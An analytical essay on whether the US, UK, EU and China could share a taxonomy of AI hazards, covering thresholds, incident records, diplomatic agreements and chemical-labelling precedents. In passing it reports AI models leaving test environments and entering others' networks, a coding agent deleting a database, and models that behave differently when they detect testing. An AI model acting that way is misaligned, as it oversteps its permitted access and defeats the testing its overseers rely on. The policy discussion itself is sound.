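Thresholds need to account for both capability and harm. In the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the first threshold is a capability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without more safeguards. After adding safeguards, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Capability works as the trigger because developers can test for it, but they need a scale of harm to decide which capabilities should be triggers. A common taxonomy would therefore need an agreed numerical scale of harm. Agreeing on one would take a lot of work, since current figures range from California's 50 casualties to MIT's million deaths.

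The acceptable level of risk also depends on the baseline. Developers can compare a model with a fixed past standard, or consider only the risk it adds to that from existing models. The Forum points out that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that the second approach can lead to "risk creep". For example, once people can download a model that attacks small companies, as they could after the release of Kimi K3, each later model of equal skill adds almost no risk. Two governments using the same category and the same number could still reach opposite decisions if they chose different baselines.

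Sorting by source helps least with counting but most with deciding what to do. Account checks and refusals of malicious requests might have stopped the gang, but they would have done nothing about the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI itself was running the model with its safeguards off. That case called for better containment and closer monitoring. Source also largely determines who is responsible, so companies and governments will argue about it more than about any other heading.

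### A record with four fields

No single way of classifying hazards serves every purpose, so a common taxonomy would probably work better as a record with four fields than as a tree that gives each case one place. Each field would have its own short list of categories. The table shows how a record for Hugging Face could have grown over time.

| Field | What Hugging Face could enter on 16 July | What OpenAI could add from 21 July |
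|---|---|---|
| Event | Break-in at a company | The model first left its test environment |
| Harm | Breach of some systems | No change |
| Capability | Hacking by an AI agent | An unreleased model with its safeguards off |
| Source | Unknown | A model acting outside its task, and a failure of containment |

Under this scheme, nobody has to reclassify the incident from misuse to malfunction. "Unknown" is a valid entry, and OpenAI can later replace it without changing the others. An American analyst could look up the incident by capability, a British one by source and a European one by harm, and all three would count the same case.

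A common taxonomy would also make counting more reliable. The World Internet Conference reports that the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news recorded about 2,700 cases in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, and passed the 2025 figure by the end of August 2026. Many of these cases have several harm labels, and the published shares are shares of all labels, so they do not show how many incidents caused each harm. Requiring one main entry per field in each record, with any others marked as secondary, would solve that. The larger problem would remain, because software gathers the cases from news stories. The figures could rise because there were more incidents or because journalists wrote more about AI.

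An event field would add paperwork. Perset and colleagues made only seven of their 29 questions compulsory, including the harm, its severity and the link between the AI system and the incident. That was sensible, since a small company in the middle of an attack has little time for forms. Adding an event field to the seven would take little extra work, because the victim can usually answer it straight away.

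Neutral wording is harder, especially for political content. If a chatbot gave the Chinese Communist Party's account of a disputed event, an American tester and a Chinese regulator could both record "answer gives one government's account of a disputed matter" and use the harm field to record their disagreement about whether it was a fault. For political content, the four fields would therefore help much more in incident reports, which can include both opinions, than in tests, where somebody has to decide in advance which answers lose points.

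The Frontier Model Forum argues that the severe risks on its list are widely recognised across jurisdictions, while cultural factors might shape how people see other AI risks. That is a fair reason to start common tests with weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour, but a weak one for leaving other risks out of the taxonomy, since discrimination appears in both the Chinese standard and European law.

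A common list also doesn't have to rank its entries. The World Internet Conference's report keeps its five areas separate from its advice on priorities, which depends on how urgent a situation is and how bad the consequences could be. It recommends fast containment for urgent but limited harms, such as a wave of fraud, and long-term monitoring for slow, widespread ones, such as changes in employment. It recommends testing before release and keeping the means to intervene where harm could be fast, widespread and irreversible. Everything else can go through routine management. Two cases from the same area can receive different treatment, and a case's priority can change as models improve. Governments could adopt the same categories and apply their own priorities.

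New hazards need a way in. For its short list of extreme risks, the Forum suggests four features:

- the model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools already allow;
- the harm could be severe and large-scale;
- there is a credible pathway to it;
- it could happen too fast to stop, or be impossible to reverse.

These features would suit the capability field, where each new entry creates a lot of work for testers. They are too strict for the event field, because bias in hiring would fail at least the last one. New entries in the event field could instead depend on a count of reports. If enough reports under "other" described the same kind of event, such as agents cooperating against their operators' instructions, the list's maintainers would name it in the next version and search old reports for earlier cases.

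## Could the four governments agree on a common list?

In 2026 two groups proposed short lists of hazards that rival governments might all accept. The shorter list came from scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, who met in London in April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The meeting was the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western researchers. In the IDAIS-London statement they asked states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and mentioned loss of control as a danger to prepare for next.

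The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, lists four categories of danger in *The Essential Convergence*, launched in Geneva in July. According to ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch, they are offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control. The group wants states to share definitions, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together, and to keep their own laws for everything else.

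The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, also proposes that states treat a model as high-risk if its training took 10^26 to 10^27 operations. Governments would probably find this harder to agree on than the hazards. The EU's threshold is 10^25, the American order relies on a secret hacking test, and the World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no computing threshold. But governments can agree on the hazards before they agree on which models to check for them.

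### Four claims behind a shared core

The case for a narrow common list rests on four claims:

1. All four governments already name cyberattacks and biological misuse as dangers of frontier AI.
2. They mean the same things by those names.
3. They can agree on a list without agreeing on which hazard matters most.
4. Sorting hazards into categories reveals no secrets.

All four governments name both hacking and biological risks, though naming a hazard is a low bar and two of them do little about biology. The American order of June 2026 has a threshold for hacking but none for pathogens, and TC260 dropped its advice on weapons from the 2025 standard for Chinese chatbots. Still, NIST lists biosecurity among CAISI's subjects, China's internet regulator flagged AI-related biological risks in September, the EU's code makes covering them compulsory, and Britain's AISI tests for them.

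Unofficial talks support this. After several rounds, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement in February. They reported "significant agreement on the nature of the biosecurity risks facing both countries" and called for joint work to assess new ones, including those that arise where AI and the life sciences overlap (NTI and CACDA, 2026).

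*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, goes too far in describing the Strategic Foresight Group's four categories as risks that nobody disputes. Its evidence mixes laws with voluntary work. For example, it cites the Shanghai AI Lab's testing framework, but no Chinese company has to pass the laboratory's tests. American federal documents also contain little about models that persuade people, apart from concerns about foreign propaganda and "ideological bias". The claim holds for hacking and biology, but only because the governments name the same hazards.

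Whether the governments mean the same thing by "cyberattack" is more doubtful, because all four, or member states in the EU's case, have intelligence services that break into other people's networks. A list that condemned AI-enabled hacking in general would condemn some of what its signatories do. The scientists in London avoided this problem by limiting their statement to "non-state actors", which they defined as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. Under that limit, the list would include a gang that attacks a hospital with ransomware, but not a foreign intelligence service that attacks the same hospital with the same model. According to the GCSP essay, government analysts have already documented hostile states using frontier models to automate attacks, so the limit leaves out much of what worries the US government.

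A common list can avoid most of the problem by describing each event without naming who caused it, since "someone used an AI system to enter a network without permission" means the same whoever did it. Biological weapons are easier to list, because the 1972 convention against them already forbids states to make them.

Close allies can agree on more. In June the security agencies of the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published a joint assessment that AI was lowering barriers for attackers and could make assumptions about cyber risk outdated within months, according to Dawn's *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms*. These five countries have shared intelligence for decades. The EU and China don't belong to the group, so its members' agreement is weak evidence of what the EU and China would accept.

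A long list of hazards would not require the four governments to agree on priorities, but a short one mostly would. If they published a list with two entries, officials would fund tests for those two, and everyone else would conclude that the rest mattered less. This happened on a small scale when discrimination was dropped from the compulsory list in the EU's code.

A long list does not have this effect, but it gives governments many more entries to disagree about, including the political ones. One solution is for experts to maintain a long list of hazard names and for governments to choose a few of them for joint work. The "core" would then be the hazards governments chose to test together, and leaving one out would not imply that it matters less.

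The advocates are right that shared headings and definitions would reveal very little. But to compare test results, countries would need to share tasks, settings and scores, and the American benchmark is classified. If any government published a detailed account of the steps a model can help with in making a pathogen, it would be useful to people who want to make one.

Chemical regulators faced a milder version of this problem. Under the UN's system for labelling chemicals, a company can keep a product's exact ingredients secret as long as it discloses the hazards. The equivalent for AI might be a shared scale, on which a government reports the level a model reached without publishing the test questions. Other governments would have to trust the result, though, and trust is lowest between the United States and China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China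 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

### What the sceptics get right

Political content could enter a common list through a category that looks neutral. Persuasion and manipulation is the most vulnerable to this of the Strategic Foresight Group's four categories. ICT4Peace says manipulation campaigns could distort the information people rely on and weaken "social trust". A Chinese official could apply that description to truthful messages urging people to protest, and an American official could apply it to DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan, with both citing the same international text.

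For this reason the scientists in London were probably wise to leave manipulation out. The EU would lose most from the omission, since manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks in its code. The four governments might still agree on a much narrower entry, such as fake videos of election candidates, since China and the EU both require labels on such videos.

American resistance to international rules is the sceptics' strongest evidence. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later, after agreeing to an alert system with Xi Jinping, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

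However, Kratsios objected to control, and a list of hazards would not impose any. The Trump administration has agreed to exchange views on AI risks with its main rival. It also continues to work through standards bodies, which Siddiqui and colleagues count among the main continuities between Biden's policy and Trump's. Washington might therefore accept a technical document from specialists long before it accepted anything resembling a treaty.

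Export controls are a different problem because China treats a US policy as a hazard. Version 3.0 of China's safety framework lists foreign restrictions on chips and software as a risk, and no American government would sign a list that did the same. So far the two countries have kept export controls separate from AI hazards. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the September proposal left out chip controls. In November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The leaders still reached an understanding on military AI, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained.

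The European Commission shares China's worry about being cut off, and has plans for losing access to foreign models. A neutral entry, such as "users suddenly lose an AI service they depend on", would cover a technical failure, a bankruptcy and an export ban. The United States might accept that wording, but China might not, because the item in its framework is there in large part to accuse somebody.

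The last complaint about such lists, that they bind nobody, is true. But a common list would still matter if regulators copied from it, as they often do with documents that don't bind them. The drafters of the EU's code and TC260 have both done this.

### What the four have signed so far

The diplomatic record shows who has been willing to join what.

| Agreement or body | US | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
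| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Network of AI institutes, November 2024 | Member | Member | Member | Not a member |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| UN scientific panel, members appointed February 2026 | Voted against | Did not oppose | Members did not oppose | Did not oppose |
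| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Party | Not a party | Not a party | Party |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | In the G20 | Proposer | In the G20 | In the G20 |

Only the Bletchley Declaration has all four governments' signatures, and it already contained most of the Strategic Foresight Group's list. The signatories wrote that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentioned problems of control. They defined none of these terms, so no government had to make concessions.

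Half a year later, in Seoul, ministers tried to be more specific and agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps non-state actors make weapons of mass destruction or evades human oversight. China didn't sign. Siddiqui and colleagues take this as a sign that the Bletchley consensus had limits, but point out that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined the companies' pledges at the same summit.

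By contrast, the Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement about inclusive and sustainable AI. China and the EU signed it, but the US and the UK refused. The British government complained that the text was unclear on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. In a speech at the summit, quoted by Siddiqui and colleagues, Vice-President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

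China stayed out of a narrow text about security, while the US and the UK stayed out of a broader one about society. Two summits are little evidence of a pattern, and China may have had other reasons for staying out in Seoul. Its position has also moved since then, as TC260's framework now covers weapons and loss of control at some length. China might now accept a security list that it avoided in 2024.

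The institutes that test models have made the most technical progress, but China has not been part of it. Their network brings together bodies from about ten governments, including the American, British and European ones. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's open models, covering general knowledge, invented facts and performance in different languages. A later exercise tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, and looked at how settings such as the number of attempts affect the score. Countries can't compare their results without this kind of work.

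In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The change may have kept the Americans comfortable, and it makes the network sound more like a body that Chinese testers could one day work with. They wouldn't have to join. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, and anyone can download that model, so the Shanghai AI Lab could run the same hacking test on it and publish the score without a developer's permission.

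The UN has the widest membership but the least American support. A 2025 resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, and a 40-member scientific panel that assesses evidence but doesn't make rules. The panel would be well suited to maintaining a common list, but the United States voted against the appointment of its members. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a different effort in the G7, which doesn't include China. At the group's summer meeting, advanced economies discussed incident sharing and a common framework among themselves.

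### The talks between Washington and Beijing

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the US and China agreed to resume talks on AI. According to a commentary in Caixin Global, there is room for technical cooperation because both governments worry about cyberattacks, the spread of powerful models and their misuse by non-state actors. These concerns are close to those on the scientists' list. Also in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the GCSP essay.

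In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council has "AI". The White House maintained that the two leaders had agreed to use its term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is small, but it suggests that the two governments could also publish different versions of a shared list.

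The more serious gap is that neither the US nor China has explained what counts as an incident. EconoTimes reports that public documents don't specify who would staff the channel, what the two sides should report or what happens after an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover testing before release and human authority over important decisions, but the Chinese summary of the agenda mentioned neither. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

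An incident in June shows how this could happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. The company found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the service had belonged to a Chinese hospital authority, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the American government was behind an intrusion from an American company's systems.

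The GCSP essay offers a draft definition of a reportable incident, which includes these events:

- theft of a model's weights;
- an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm;
- failure of a biological safeguard;
- deception that gets past safety measures;
- behaviour outside intended limits;
- a significant loss of control.

Some of these would work better than others. A theft of weights and an agent's attack on somebody's network are both clear events. "Failure of a biological safeguard" would produce too many reports, because AISI has found a way around the protections of every system it has tested. "Behaviour outside intended limits" covers the coding agent that deleted a customer's database, which a foreign government doesn't need to know about. The essay's 72-hour reporting window is also far too long when the purpose is to stop a foreign government from retaliating. A better rule for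 this channel might be for each side to report, within hours, any AI system of its own that has entered the other's networks without authorisation.

The November meeting in Shenzhen produced an understanding on a different hazard, the military use of AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The understanding extends a Biden-era agreement that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

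The clearest US-China agreement on AI is therefore missing from most of the lists compared so far. The EU's AI Act and the World Internet Conference both leave out military uses, and the American order is about models that companies release. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Britain's proposal

The Manchester Compact would go to the G20, the one forum in the table that includes all four governments and hasn't yet considered a list. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks. Each measure needs a definition of what to intervene in, report or check, so the negotiators will end up writing at least part of a hazard list.

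The G20 works by consensus, so Washington and Beijing each have a veto. The most likely result is another text like the Bletchley Declaration, with a strong sentence on human control and nothing testable. But human control is a better subject for talks in 2027 than it would have been in 2025. China's framework makes it a governing principle, the EU's code defines it, and Bessent has spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". If the talks fail, Britain will have gone a year with neither an agreement nor its own AI law, because the government wants an agreement before it legislates.

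### Two common lists that exist

All four governments already classify chemical hazards under a single system, the UN's Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), which sorts substances by the harm they can do. A substance belongs in the most toxic category if swallowing 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals, and in the fourth category if it takes between 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram.

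When countries adopt the system, they can leave out a whole class of hazard, or the mildest category within a class, but they are supposed to use the common criteria for the hazards they cover. The American workplace rules leave out environmental hazards because the agency that wrote them regulates only workplaces. The EU leaves out the mildest category of acute poisons, and Britain kept the EU's version when it left the bloc. China has put the system into its national standards. Each government decides for itself what to ban, tax or allow.

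Governments asked for a common system for classifying chemicals at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, and a UN committee adopted one ten years later. The United States, Canada and the EU already had classification systems that measured roughly the same properties, so the committee was merging similar lists. It also helped that exporters wanted to stop relabelling the same drum for each market, and that a chemical such as methanol is equally toxic in every country.

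AI has much less of this. No company sells its best models in all four markets, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer theirs in mainland China. Chinese developers, whose open models are used everywhere, would gain more from a common system than American developers would. Measurement is an even bigger obstacle. What a model can do depends on its tools, its safeguards and how long the tester lets it run, and developers release new versions every few months. Some models have also detected that they were being tested and behaved differently, which chemicals can't do.

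The other precedent requires much less of governments. In 2020 the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, published a list of 302 hazards, including hail, earthquakes, epidemics, malware, data breaches and civil unrest. They followed it with a short profile of each hazard, with a definition, its source and notes on measurement. The list doesn't rank the hazards, and countries can use it when they record losses from disasters.

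This list exists because experts wrote it without governments negotiating each line. For most hazards, the experts could borrow a definition from a recognised authority, such as the World Meteorological Organization for storms. Governments have tolerated an entry for civil unrest because it assigns no blame and triggers no action. That also makes the list weak, since a government can ignore all of it without consequence.

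AI hazards have no equivalent of the meteorologists. The international AI safety review has Chinese, British and European advisers but no American nominee, the US opposes the UN panel, the network of institutes excludes China, and the World Internet Conference's writing group is entirely Chinese. The best remaining candidate is probably the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations. American, British, Chinese and European standards bodies all take part, and in 2022 the committee published a common vocabulary for AI. Its work is slow, and its members include engineers and companies as well as officials, but nobody has withdrawn from it.

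### Three outcomes

| | One list | Shared core with national annexes | Crosswalk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments agree on | Every category and definition | A few definitions, with the rest left to each government | Nothing, because experts match the existing lists |
| What it would make possible | Comparing all tests and incidents | Comparing some tests, and alerts about some incidents | Seeing where the same words differ in meaning |
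| Main obstacle | Political content and export controls | Agreeing on what counts as an incident | Keeping up with changes to the lists |

Work on a crosswalk can start at once because no government has to sign it. Keeping it current would be harder, since China revises its framework every September and an American president can replace the federal list in a day. A crosswalk can also flag that two tests aren't comparable, but it can't make them comparable.

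A common list would be more useful if it were based on shared evidence. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) has proposed a project to map how people misuse AI in several countries and brief governments and testing institutes, so that they have "a common reading of the phenomenon". It planned a first report for November. Governments would find it easier to agree on names for cases they had all looked at.

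The four governments are very unlikely to adopt one list in full within the next few years. China would have to give up its content categories or the others would have to accept them, and neither side has a reason to. Chemical regulators didn't manage this either, which is why the Globally Harmonized System (GHS) is divided into building blocks that each country can choose whether to adopt.

A shared core list, with an annex for each government's own concerns, is the version worth trying for. The core could contain three kinds of event, described without assigning blame: an AI system enters a network without authorisation, gives substantial help towards a biological weapon, or keeps acting after its operator has tried to stop it. China could keep subversion in its annex, the EU discrimination, and the United States foreign propaganda. Hacking would be the easiest to agree on, because testers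 in all four places already measure it. Agreement on biological weapons would mostly be limited to definitions, since few governments would share their tests. Agreement on loss of control is the least certain, because the American government has only just returned to the subject.

Governments may also start warning each other about incidents before they formally agree on a list. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without agreeing which events called for its use. They signed such an agreement in 1971, when each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The United States and China now have a channel but no agreed definitions of the incidents it covers. If they use it for a few real incidents, they will have cases to discuss, and those discussions may produce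 the first shared category sooner than a summit would.
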